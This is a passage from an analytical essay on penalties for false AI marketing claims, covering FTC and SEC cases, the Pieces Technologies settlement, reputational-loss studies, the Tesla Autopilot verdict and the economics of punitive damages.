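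The FTC also usually cannot seek civil penalties, which can exceed what customers lost. Troutman lists them among the agency's remedies, but a first deceptive claim that violates only Section 5 carries none. The FTC can seek them if a company violates an existing order, knowingly breaks one of the agency's specific rules, or knowingly does something that a "notice of penalty offenses" has warned it about. To give this notice, the FTC sends the company an earlier decision that found the same practice unlawful.

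The earlier decision must come from a contested case, so the seven settlements in the table cannot support a notice. In 2023 the FTC relied on older rulings on unsupported advertising to send notices to almost 700 companies, mainly sellers of health products. It could send similar notices to AI vendors without any new law, which would raise the penalty for a knowing first offence well above zero. However, the FTC has described companies that kept making deceptive earnings claims after receiving notices about money-making schemes and endorsements.

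### A judgment that nobody could collect

Air AI sold coaching, software and resale licenses to small businesses, along with a "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. According to the FTC, some buyers lost as much as $250,000. The agency charged the company with breaking FTC rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. Violations of such rules let the agency ask a court for refunds without first winning an administrative order.

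The FTC obtained an $18 million judgment against Air AI Technologies and its operators, but suspended all but $50,000, or about 0.3%, because they could not pay. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026), the suspension depends on the defendants' sworn financial disclosures. This condition discourages them from hiding money, but it cannot recover money they have already spent.

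So AMG only partly explains why payments are small. Restoring the FTC's old power would help against a company like accessiBe, which could pay at least $1 million. It would have changed little for Air AI, which could not pay most of what it owed. The order's ban on selling business opportunities probably matters more there, because it removes a source of future income that the operators would otherwise keep.

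The FTC can obtain larger sums, as it did in refunds from Cleo AI, when it has a direct legal route to the money and the company can pay. It also brought that complaint under a federal statute on online subscriptions, which lets it seek refunds and penalties for a first offence. A company can therefore owe more for making its subscription hard to cancel than for inventing its accuracy rate.

### What an order adds

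Once a company is under a final order, each violation of that order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, according to the FTC. At the maximum, 377 violations could cost the vendor in the earlier example all of its $20 million in assets. The actual total would depend on the court, which might count one advertisement as one violation or as hundreds and can set a penalty below the maximum.

An order also makes a second offence easier to catch. Under its final FTC order, Workado must keep the evidence behind any claim about how well its detector works, tell eligible customers about the settlement, and file four annual compliance reports. If it advertises another accuracy figure, the agency can ask for that evidence. All three parts of p should therefore be higher than for the first offence.

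The protection is narrow, however. Workado's final order covers AI content detection products, and the FTC's order against IntelliVision covers facial recognition, so a false claim about an unrelated product could again count as a first offence. Orders that bind only a company may also fail to stop the person behind it. In the FBA Machine case, the FTC alleged that the operator had first run the scheme as Passive Scaling, then renamed it after customers sought refunds and sued. Naming the owners, as the agency did there and in the Air AI case, makes it harder for them to continue under a new name.

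None of this yet applies to a company that has never been caught. It can make one false claim, keep most of the gain if the FTC settles without requiring a payment, and become careful afterwards. Orders are therefore much better at preventing repeated false claims than at deterring the first one.

### The reversal of the Rytr order

The FTC can also set aside its own orders, as it did with Rytr's. In 2024, it charged that Rytr gave its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a doctrine that makes a company liable for supplying others with the tools to deceive. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or tens of thousands of reviews. The settlement barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials. The commission approved it 3–2, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting.

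Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC reopened the case and vacated the order. DLA Piper calls this rare and reports that the agency criticized the breadth of the "means and instrumentalities" charge. BABL AI's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* links the decision to the administration's AI policy and notes that deceptive reviews remain unlawful.

The Rytr reversal is weak evidence of how the agency treats false AI claims. Rytr's tool did roughly what the company advertised, and any lies would have come from the people who published the reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak had voted for the cases against DoNotPay, Evolv and accessiBe. In May 2026, the FTC used the doctrine it had used against Rytr against CMG's two partners, which had supplied the misleading sales material. Still, companies now know that an order can end early if the agency changes its mind,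 which slightly weakens the threat an order carries.

### Ferguson's case for enforcement

Ferguson presents these cases as help for the AI industry. In Senate testimony in April 2026, he described the aim as "encouraging growth in the AI market by targeting bad actors", as Fleischaker reports. In December 2025, he said that AI companies' representations were "not infrequently" wildly inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026). Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust the market.

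The economic reasoning behind this is sound, because false claims can drive honest suppliers out of a market. Suppose a working AI text detector is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $60 to supply, while a useless one is worth nothing and costs $5. If half the detectors on sale are useless and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $50, the average value of a detector. The honest supplier can't cover its costs and leaves, while the useless product stays on sale. Removing enough false claims would let honest suppliers charge what their product is worth.

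If the FTC removes one useless detector out of many, buyers have almost as much reason for doubt as before. The FTC's order against Workado would help Workado's competitors mainly if other vendors read it and checked their own figures. Business buyers may benefit most, since seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count involved claims made to businesses, and businesses often sign larger contracts than consumers do.

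The policy statement on AI accuracy that the FTC proposed in July 2026 could work against Ferguson's aim. It warns companies against altering outputs to comply with certain state laws, including Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A company could therefore risk a federal deception charge for following a state law. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government should not make itself the arbiter of truth and that the FTC should return to protecting consumers. A vague theory of deception is also more likely to cause over-deterrence than a rule that a company advertising 98% accuracy must have tests showing it.

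### Texas and a hallucination rate

State attorneys general enforce state consumer laws, and AMG does not bind them. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarized patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

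Supporting a claim of one severe error per 100,000 summaries would require checking roughly 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error. A company that finds no severe errors in a sample can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three divided by the number of summaries checked. Somebody would also have to decide which errors count as severe, and that definition could change the rate more than any improvement in the software.

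If Pieces advertises such a metric, the settlement requires it to explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or to have an independent auditor support the claim. The company must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products. These duties last five years, and the company paid no fine.

Texas imposed no fine, although state law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation even for a first offence. Agencies with the power to impose penalties do not always use it. The state may have doubted its evidence, or may have cared more about getting hospitals accurate information quickly.

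### Do such cases change advertising or firm value?

No study has measured how the FTC's AI cases affect what other companies say. The best evidence comes from older cases about ordinary products. In *The Effects of FTC Advertising Regulation*, Sam Peltzman (1981) examined companies the FTC had charged with deceptive advertising, mostly in the 1960s and early 1970s. He compared advertising for the targeted brands before and after each case, and used an event study to measure how each company's share price moved relative to the market when news of the case broke.

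Advertising for the targeted brands fell, and the companies lost a few percent of their market value. These losses were far larger than the direct cost of the orders, which usually only required the company to stop. For a company worth $1 billion, a 1% loss is $10 million, ten times what accessiBe paid. If investors reacted the same way to AI cases, the FTC could deter listed companies without collecting any money.

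However, most of the companies in the table have no listed shares of their own. Evolv is the exception, but it also had to explain accounting errors, so its share price doesn't show the effect of the FTC's case alone. The companies Peltzman studied also owned well-known consumer brands, which had more reputation to lose than a little-known startup.

In *Demand for "Healthy" Products* (2017), Anita Rao and Emily Wang used retail purchase data to compare demand for four popular products before and after their makers stopped making false health claims under settlements with the FTC. Monthly revenue fell by 12% to 67%, depending on the product.

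Bad publicity from the settlement might explain part of a fall like that, but the removal of the claim probably explains much of it, since many shoppers never hear about an FTC case. Even an order without a fine can hurt a company, because ending a false claim takes away a large amount of future revenue. But the claim had been bringing in revenue every month until it stopped, and the company keeps that money if the order requires no payment.

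## The Securities and Exchange Commission's AI cases and the market's own penalty

The SEC has more power than the FTC over a company's first false claim. It can seek civil penalties without an earlier order, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges over the same conduct. So far, though, companies have paid little to settle the SEC's AI cases, and founders have faced the more serious threats.

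The table covers four settlements and two failed start-ups whose founders were charged with crimes. The defendants who settled did not admit the SEC's findings, and the allegations about Nate and AllHere are unproven.

| Company | Claim | What the government found or alleged | Money raised | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI predicted which companies and trends would succeed | It did not have the AI capability it advertised | Not at issue | $225,000 |
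| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It did not have the AI capability it advertised | Not at issue | $175,000 |
| Presto Automation | Its voice AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People helped with the vast majority of orders | Not stated | No fine |
| GenesisAI | Its marketplace for AI models had a waitlist and would earn up to $250 million by 2024 | The marketplace was never viable and had no waitlist | Over $5.3 million | Founder to pay about $109,000 |
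| Nate | Its app used AI to complete purchases without human help | Contractors entered the orders by hand | Over $42 million | Civil and criminal charges |
| AllHere | It earned $3.7 million in 2020 and served large school districts | It earned about $11,000 and had no contracts with several of them | Nearly $10 million | Criminal charges |

### What the settlements cost

The SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, in March 2024 under the Investment Advisers Act. It also faulted both for lacking procedures to catch false statements, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of these cases. Parts of the Act require only negligence, so the SEC did not have to prove scienter. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which the SEC used against GenesisAI, also requires only negligence.

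Registered advisers face inspections, but most AI vendors do not. SEC examiners learned in 2021 that Delphia had not used its clients' data as advertised, according to the SEC's order, but the company kept making some of the claims until 2023. If the probability of a sanction is 5%, Delphia's $225,000 fine amounts to an expected penalty of $11,250.

Presto sold its voice system to restaurants. In January 2025, the SEC found that the company had first used another firm's technology without disclosing it, and that its own later version relied heavily on people. The SEC had begun investigating in 2023, and Bloomberg reported that December that off-site workers, some of them in the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of orders. By the time Presto settled, Nasdaq had delisted its shares. A large fine might have been impossible to collect, and part of it would have fallen on the shareholders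 whom the claims had misled.

GenesisAI raised its money from more than 4,000 people, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). They invested roughly $1,300 each on average, too little to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile for most of them. The founder's payment equals about 2% of the amount raised. The four settlements total about $509,000, less than a quarter of what the FTC's seven cases brought in.

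### Nate and AllHere

Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the shopping app succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. According to Quinn Emanuel, the government alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" because workers in a Philippine call center, and later in Romania, placed the orders. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that tracked automation and gave investors' own orders priority so they would go smoothly. If prosecutors can prove this, they should have little trouble proving intent. It would also explain why testing the app did not show that the claim was false, since buyers cannot tell an order quickly entered by a person from an automated one.

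A news article questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022. Saniger allegedly replied that people handled only a few tasks, such as payment risk and unusual purchases. The company collapsed about a year later. The SEC sued in April 2025, almost three years after the article, and is seeking disgorgement, a civil penalty and a ban on serving as an officer or director, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). Prosecutors indicted Saniger the same day for securities and wire fraud. These were the first AI-washing cases under the second Trump administration, according to Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025).

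The charges against AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, concern the company's revenue, cash and customers rather than what its AI could do. AllHere built an AI assistant for the Los Angeles school district under a real $6 million contract, according to Fittes (2024), *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege*. Prosecutors allege that Smith-Griffin inflated the company's finances to obtain millions of dollars from investors, according to the Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). She also allegedly set up a fake email address in a financial consultant's name to send investors false information. The SEC does not appear to have filed a parallel case.

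A former AllHere employee also said he had warned the district that the company's handling of student data broke district policy. Fittes notes the indictment does not address this. Parents probably care more about their children's data than about a vendor's revenue, but a false revenue figure is much easier to prove in court.

### Punishing founders when the company cannot pay

Fining Nate or AllHere now would achieve little. Nate has collapsed, AllHere filed for liquidation in August 2024, and in a liquidation a fine is generally paid only after ordinary debts. A case against the founder can still recover what the founder personally gained. It can also lead to prison or a ban on running public companies, and neither depends on how much money the founder has left.

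Suppose a founder would personally gain $2 million from a false claim and has $3 million in assets. If fines were the only punishment, the probability of a sanction would have to reach 67% to cancel the gain. If the founder would give up another $10 million to avoid the likely prison term, the whole punishment is equivalent to losing $13 million, and a probability of about 15% is enough. That is still above the rough range of 1% to 12% estimated earlier. The chance of prison is also lower than the chance of a civil sanction, because prosecutors must prove willful fraud beyond a reasonable doubt.

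Prison can be a far heavier sanction than anything the SEC obtains. Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos raised more than $700 million, settled with the SEC for a $500,000 penalty, a ten-year ban and the return of shares. A criminal court later sentenced her to more than eleven years in prison.

Sentences in AI cases have been lighter so far. Kubient, an advertising technology company, said its AI tool prevented about 300% more ad fraud than competing products, but the SEC alleged that no data supported the claim. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and received a year and a day in prison. In August 2026, a Nevada jury convicted Brent Kovar, who had taken about $24 million from at least 400 investors for a business that supposedly ran on AI (Faridi, 2026, *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty In Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud*).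 Prosecutors described the business as a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

Neither start-up founder's case had reached a verdict in the latest reports. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and is free on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a conference for November 5. Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024 (Inner City Press, 2024). By April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to Law360's case page, *USA v. Smith-Grffin* (2024).

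Much of the conduct in these prosecutions would be criminal without any AI. Inventing revenue or running a Ponzi scheme is fraud at any company. The same is true of the $12.3 million crypto scheme with fake AI trading bots that the SEC sued over in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026). Nate's case is a better test of whether lying about the AI itself can send a founder to prison. Quinn Emanuel describes it as the first AI-disclosure case to head for trial instead of a settlement.

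Even a conviction may not last. Trevor Milton founded the truck maker Nikola, which released a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving but was rolling downhill. A jury convicted him of fraud, but the president fully pardoned him in March 2025. A founder who thinks a pardon is possible will be less deterred by the threat of prison.

### Fewer cases, and whether that matters

The SEC is bringing fewer enforcement actions overall. It filed 583 in fiscal 2024 and 456 in fiscal 2025 (SEC, 2026, fiscal 2025 results). In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, it filed 348 and obtained orders for $343 million in civil penalties (SEC, 2026).

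Penalties are harder to compare because the SEC gives two figures for fiscal 2025, a headline total of $7.2 billion and an adjusted total of $1.3 billion. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) explains that the adjusted total leaves out certain judgments and amounts the SEC treated as already satisfied. Using the adjusted total, penalties fell by about 74% from the previous year.

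The SEC argues that such totals do not measure effectiveness. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said that actions and financial remedies "are not the only or most telling measures". The agency points to 95 earlier cases against firms that failed to keep records of business messages sent outside official channels. Those cases produced $2.3 billion in penalties, but the current Commission says they identified no direct harm to investors. It also says that fraud cases can take two years or more to show results.

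This is a fair objection to judging the agency by its totals, because dropping record-keeping cases would lower both numbers without making it any safer to lie about AI. But the objection does not show that deterrence has improved. To show that, the SEC would need to know what share of false AI claims end in a sanction, and its annual results do not separate AI cases from the rest.

The SEC's fiscal 2025 figures give a rough idea of how often an investigation leads to a case. The agency closed 1,095 matters after investigating possible violations and filed 303 standalone actions, meaning cases that did not follow from an earlier conviction or order. If each action came from one investigation, about 22% of investigations (303 of 1,398) ended in a case. That is close to the 18% used earlier for the SEC's share of detected accounting problems. However, some investigations produce several actions,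 and many of the closed matters may have involved no violation.

David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information," he said. Reuters did not name any company under review. Woodcock's warning could deter some false claims before any case is brought, but that effect will fade if no cases follow.

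Detection may improve too. WilmerHale expects the SEC's new analytics office to use AI to spot anomalies earlier. Software could flag contradictions between a listed company's annual report and its earnings calls, but it would have had little material to analyze on Nate, a private company.

### How much a damaged reputation costs

Small fines would matter less if investors and customers punished dishonest companies themselves. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 US companies that faced enforcement for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. They measured how much market value each company lost as the news came out, then subtracted the value that the false accounts had added and the cost of fines and lawsuits. They attributed the remainder to lost reputation, since customers, suppliers and lenders offer worse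 terms to a company they no longer trust.

For every dollar that false accounts had added to its value, the average company lost that dollar plus another $3.08. Legal penalties accounted for $0.36 of the extra loss and damage to reputation for $2.71, about 7.5 times as much. The reputational figure is the loss left over after subtracting the false gain and the legal penalties, so it may also include the effect of other bad news, such as signs that the business had worse prospects than investors thought.

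In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found a similar ratio in the UK. Across about 40 cases against listed companies between 2001 and 2011, reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines. UK regulators usually announced a case only after deciding the penalty, so the news reached the market all at once and its effect on the share price was easier to isolate.

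Those losses followed misconduct that harmed customers or investors, but not misconduct that harmed third parties. Some safety claims are about protecting third parties. The people most at risk from biased facial recognition, for example, are those the software misidentifies, who are usually not its buyers. If the UK pattern holds for AI, a company that overstates how well it protects third parties may lose little business when the overstatement is exposed.

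Regulators cannot rely on either ratio as a multiplier. Nine times Delphia's fine is about $2 million, but Presto was not fined, so the same calculation gives zero even though Presto may well have lost customers.

Reputational damage can still be a bigger threat than the fine, because it can happen without a sanction. Suppose the vendor that gains $5 million by claiming a 90% resolution rate would face a $2 million fine if sanctioned and would lose $15 million in future business, 7.5 times the fine, if customers found out. With a 25% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a sanction, its expected loss is $3.85 million, almost all of it from reputational damage. That is less than the $5 million gain, so the false claim is still profitable.

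The result depends heavily on the detection rate. The expected loss is only about $0.9 million at 6%, a rate from the earlier range, and about $5.2 million at 33%, which is just enough to cancel the gain.

Start-ups probably have less to fear than this example suggests, because both ratios come from listed companies. A start-up that will close unless it raises money this year has little future business to lose.

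### Do customers mind a false boast?

Customers may not punish a false claim about AI even when they learn the truth. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 US participants to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company. The company said either that it used AI or that it did not. Participants next read that they had fallen ill a few months later and that the insurer had covered less than they expected. They then learned whether the company had really used AI to calculate their coverage.

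Participants rated the company from 1 to 7, and also rated how likely they were to renew.

| What the company said | What it did | Attitude | Likelihood of renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Uses AI | Did not use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Does not use AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| Does not use AI | Did not use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 |

The company that falsely claimed to use AI scored about the same as the one that truthfully claimed to, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant. But the company that secretly used AI scored far below the one that truthfully denied using it. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that people have come to expect companies to exaggerate their use of AI, but see hiding it as a betrayal.

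For deterrence, the more important comparison is between the two options open to a company without AI, which can falsely claim to use it or admit that it doesn't. In this experiment, the false claim scored 2.44 and the honest admission 3.39, so an insurer without AI would have done better to tell the truth. That gap can't be read purely as a punishment for lying, because participants may have disliked any insurer that advertised AI. The insurer that truthfully said it used AI scored just as badly as the one that lied, and it had used AI to calculate a disappointing payout.

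Ratings were also low in every group, perhaps because each participant had just read about an insurer that paid too little. That left less room for a lie to lower them further. And the lie was about whether the company used AI, not how well the AI worked. A customer whose software performs far worse than promised has a much stronger reason to leave.

The experiment also made exposure certain, since everyone learned the truth on the next screen. Real customers often never find out. The students who tried the fake AI mouse suspected nothing, and neither experiment gave its participants a way to check. Lost reputation can add to a small fine, but it cannot make up for a low chance of detection, because customers and investors do not punish a claim they still believe. Anything that makes exposure more likely, such as the SEC's bounties for insiders, raises the expected reputational loss along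 with the expected penalty.

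## The Tesla Autopilot verdict and the limits of multiplied penalties

When most violations go unpunished, a court can try to make up for it by charging the few offenders it reaches more than the harm they did. US juries do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. It was the first US case to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by the defense law firm WSHB.

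### What the jury decided

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph and overrode its 45 mph limit for such roads. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe but did not warn him or brake, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The crash pushed the Tahoe into two people, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

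The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not built for and did too little to make them watch the road. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he owned the car. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, each strikeout disabled Autopilot only until he put the car in park and then back into drive. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly, because its warnings about where to use Autopilot were in an electronic manual that one of their experts called difficult to access.

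The jury put the total harm at $129 million. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation is therefore $42.57 million.

### What part the marketing played

*Benavides* was a product-liability case, and the jury did not have to decide whether Tesla had advertised Autopilot falsely. The plaintiffs had also sued for negligent misrepresentation, but Judge Beth Bloom dismissed that claim before trial. Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not relied on Tesla's statements. A false statement about safety can therefore injure people who have no right to sue for misrepresentation.

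One of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, and a company's statements help create that expectation. Tesla had told viewers in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) says the judge admitted general statements about Autopilot by its chief executive, Elon Musk, because they could help the jury decide what consumers expected. Overstating what a product can do may therefore make it easier to call the product defective.

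Accounts differ on whether the marketing also explains the punitive damages. WSHB treats it as a major reason for the $200 million. Tesla says the judge ruled at the end of the evidence that Musk's statements could not support punitive damages, because McGee had never heard them. WSHB relies mainly on a pretrial ruling, so the later ruling, if Tesla describes it correctly, is better evidence of what the jury was legally allowed to consider. The jury may have considered Musk's statements anyway. By Tesla's own account, the plaintiffs' lawyers dwelt on his words in closing and urged the jury to make the company speak more prudently.

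The verdict gives companies a reason to avoid exaggerating the safety of a product that can kill someone. It is much less of a threat to a vendor whose false claim only makes customers overpay, since nobody suffers the kind of injury that led to this trial.

### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group supporting Tesla, argues that Florida allows punitive damages only on "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It says a company that met industry standards and warned its drivers should not be subject to them.

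Tesla's best precedent is probably *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Before the trial, Judge Bloom distinguished that case partly because its record seemed to contain no evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers. Tesla disputes this. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

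### Polinsky and Shavell's rule

The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the standard argument for multiplying damages in *Punitive Damages* (1998). Let H be the harm, p the chance that a company causing such harm has to pay for it, and D the total damages when it does. The company's expected payment is p × D. For that to equal the harm,

p × D = H, so D = H / p

Compensation already accounts for H, which leaves a punitive part of

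H / p − H = H(1 − p) / p

If p is 25%, total damages should be four times the harm, one quarter of it compensatory and three quarters punitive. If p is 100%, there should be no punitive damages, however badly the company behaved. Polinsky and Shavell applied this to the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Exxon had no chance of escaping notice, so they saw no need for punitive damages to deter such spills.

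For Tesla, H is $42.57 million and D is $242.57 million, so the verdict fits the rule if companies in Tesla's position have to pay about 17.5% of the time (H divided by D). If the full $129 million counts as the harm, the same $200 million in punitive damages implies a p of 39%.

The p for Autopilot crashes is hard to estimate. Before the trial, Marquette Law School counted more than a dozen US deaths linked to Autopilot and no significant finding of liability against Tesla in a litigated case. One verdict for thirteen deaths would put p at about 8%, but that leaves out settlements, which also cost Tesla money, and includes crashes for which Tesla may not have been to blame. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that many similar cases ended in dismissal or settlement, and that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement in this one. Victims'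 families know that a crash has happened, whereas buyers may never learn that a claim was false, so a multiplier suited to crashes would be too low for most false AI claims.

There is no sign that the jury reasoned this way. Florida's standard for punitive damages concerns how badly the defendant behaved, not the chance of escaping liability. According to Tesla, which denies any cover-up, one of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, told the press that the jury was responding to a "cover up" of crash data. Concealment does lower p, so punishing it at least moves damages in the direction the rule recommends.

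Experiments suggest that jurors ignore the probability of detection even when they know it. In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (2000), Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman gave people similar cases with different chances of detection, and the punitive damages they chose did not rise when detection was less likely. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* (2001), W. Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors instructions based on Polinsky and Shavell's formula, and many still failed to apply it. Leaving the calculation to a regulator or writing it into a statute is more promising than asking a jury to do it.

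### Harm or gain

Polinsky and Shavell multiply the harm, but a penalty can also be based on the offender's gain. Their earlier paper, *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim or the Gain to the Injurer?* (1994), argued that harm is usually the safer base because courts make mistakes. The vendor in the first example gained $5 million and did $8 million of harm, with a p of 5%. If a court underestimates the gain by 10%, it sets the fine at $90 million instead of $100 million. The expected penalty is then $4.5 million, so the vendor can still expect to profit from lying. If the court underestimates the harm by 10%, the fine is $144 million and the expected penalty is $7.2 million, which still exceeds the gain.

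Harm is a worse base for a multiplied fine than profit when a lie earns more than the harm it does. Suppose a false safety claim wins a company $50 million in profit and, because no accident happens, does only $8 million of measurable harm. Even if a fine based on harm were multiplied to offset exactly the chance of escaping punishment, the company would still come out far ahead on average. Economists often accept that result for useful but risky activities such as driving, where a gain larger than the harm means that society is better off. Accepting it makes little sense for a deliberate lie, because the profit comes largely from misled customers and honest rivals. A court could avoid the problem by multiplying the harm or the profit, whichever is larger.

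For an honest mistake, harm remains the better base for the penalty. The company was trying to do something useful, so the aim is to make it take reasonable care, not to make the activity unprofitable.

### Who can pay a multiplied penalty

Tesla held about $37 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2025, so it could pay the Benavides judgment many times over. A multiplied penalty can deter a company with that much money, but it does little to deter the far smaller companies in most of the FTC's and SEC's AI cases.

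Heavy liability can also encourage companies to become judgment-proof. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small US corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. They studied industries that exposed workers to hazards such as toxic substances, and nobody has shown the same effect in AI. But a large company could leave its boldest claims to a subsidiary or reseller with few assets. Courts can sometimes hold the parent company responsible, but this takes another lawsuit.

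### The constitutional ratio

The Constitution limits punitive damages even against a company that can pay them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a Utah jury had awarded $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that had mishandled a claim, while compensation was $1 million. The Supreme Court held that the award violated due process. It said few awards would be constitutional if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation exceeded single digits, and that when compensation is substantial, punitive damages equal to it may be the limit.

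The case directly tested the multiplier argument. Utah's highest court had defended the award partly by arguing that State Farm's misconduct was so well hidden that courts would punish it in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, that would justify $50 billion in total damages. The Supreme Court replied that the rarity of punishment had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered, though it repeated that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. That makes a multiplier harder to defend, because its purpose is to account for cases that never reach court.

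If punitive damages are r times compensation, total damages are (1 + r) times the harm, which is enough to deter only when p is at least 1 / (1 + r). The table applies this formula to Tesla's $42.57 million share.

| Ratio | Punitive damages | Total | Lowest p at which the total is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million | 100% |
| 1 to 1 | $42.6 million | $85.1 million | 50% |
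| 3 to 1 | $127.7 million | $170.3 million | 25% |
| 4.7 to 1 (the verdict) | $200 million | $242.6 million | 18% |
| 9 to 1 | $383.1 million | $425.7 million | 10% |

For false AI claims, the earlier rough range for p was 1% to 12%. At 12%, the rule requires a ratio of about 7 to 1, which a court might uphold if the compensation is small. At 5% the required ratio is 19 to 1, and at 1% it is 99 to 1. Punitive damages can therefore make up for a low p only near the top of the range.

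Florida also caps punitive damages at three times compensation in most cases, and the parties disagree over which compensation figure to multiply. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million, which puts the cap at $387 million and leaves the award intact. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), from business groups supporting Tesla, argues for using only Tesla's $42.57 million share. It points out that with the larger base, a company 1% responsible for $1 million in damages would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages, a ratio of 300 to 1.

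The Supreme Court also compares punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct. The Chamber notes that federal vehicle-safety law sets a maximum of $21,000 per vehicle and $105 million for a related series of violations. A low statutory penalty can therefore also limit a jury's award. This is a problem for deterring false advertising, because a first offence under the FTC Act usually carries no civil penalty.

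### When nobody knows p

Dividing the harm by p requires an estimate of p, and when p is low, small errors in that estimate change the total greatly. For $8 million of harm, the right total is $800 million if p is 1% and $160 million if p is 5%. No court could tell which of these is correct from the evidence now available on AI claims.

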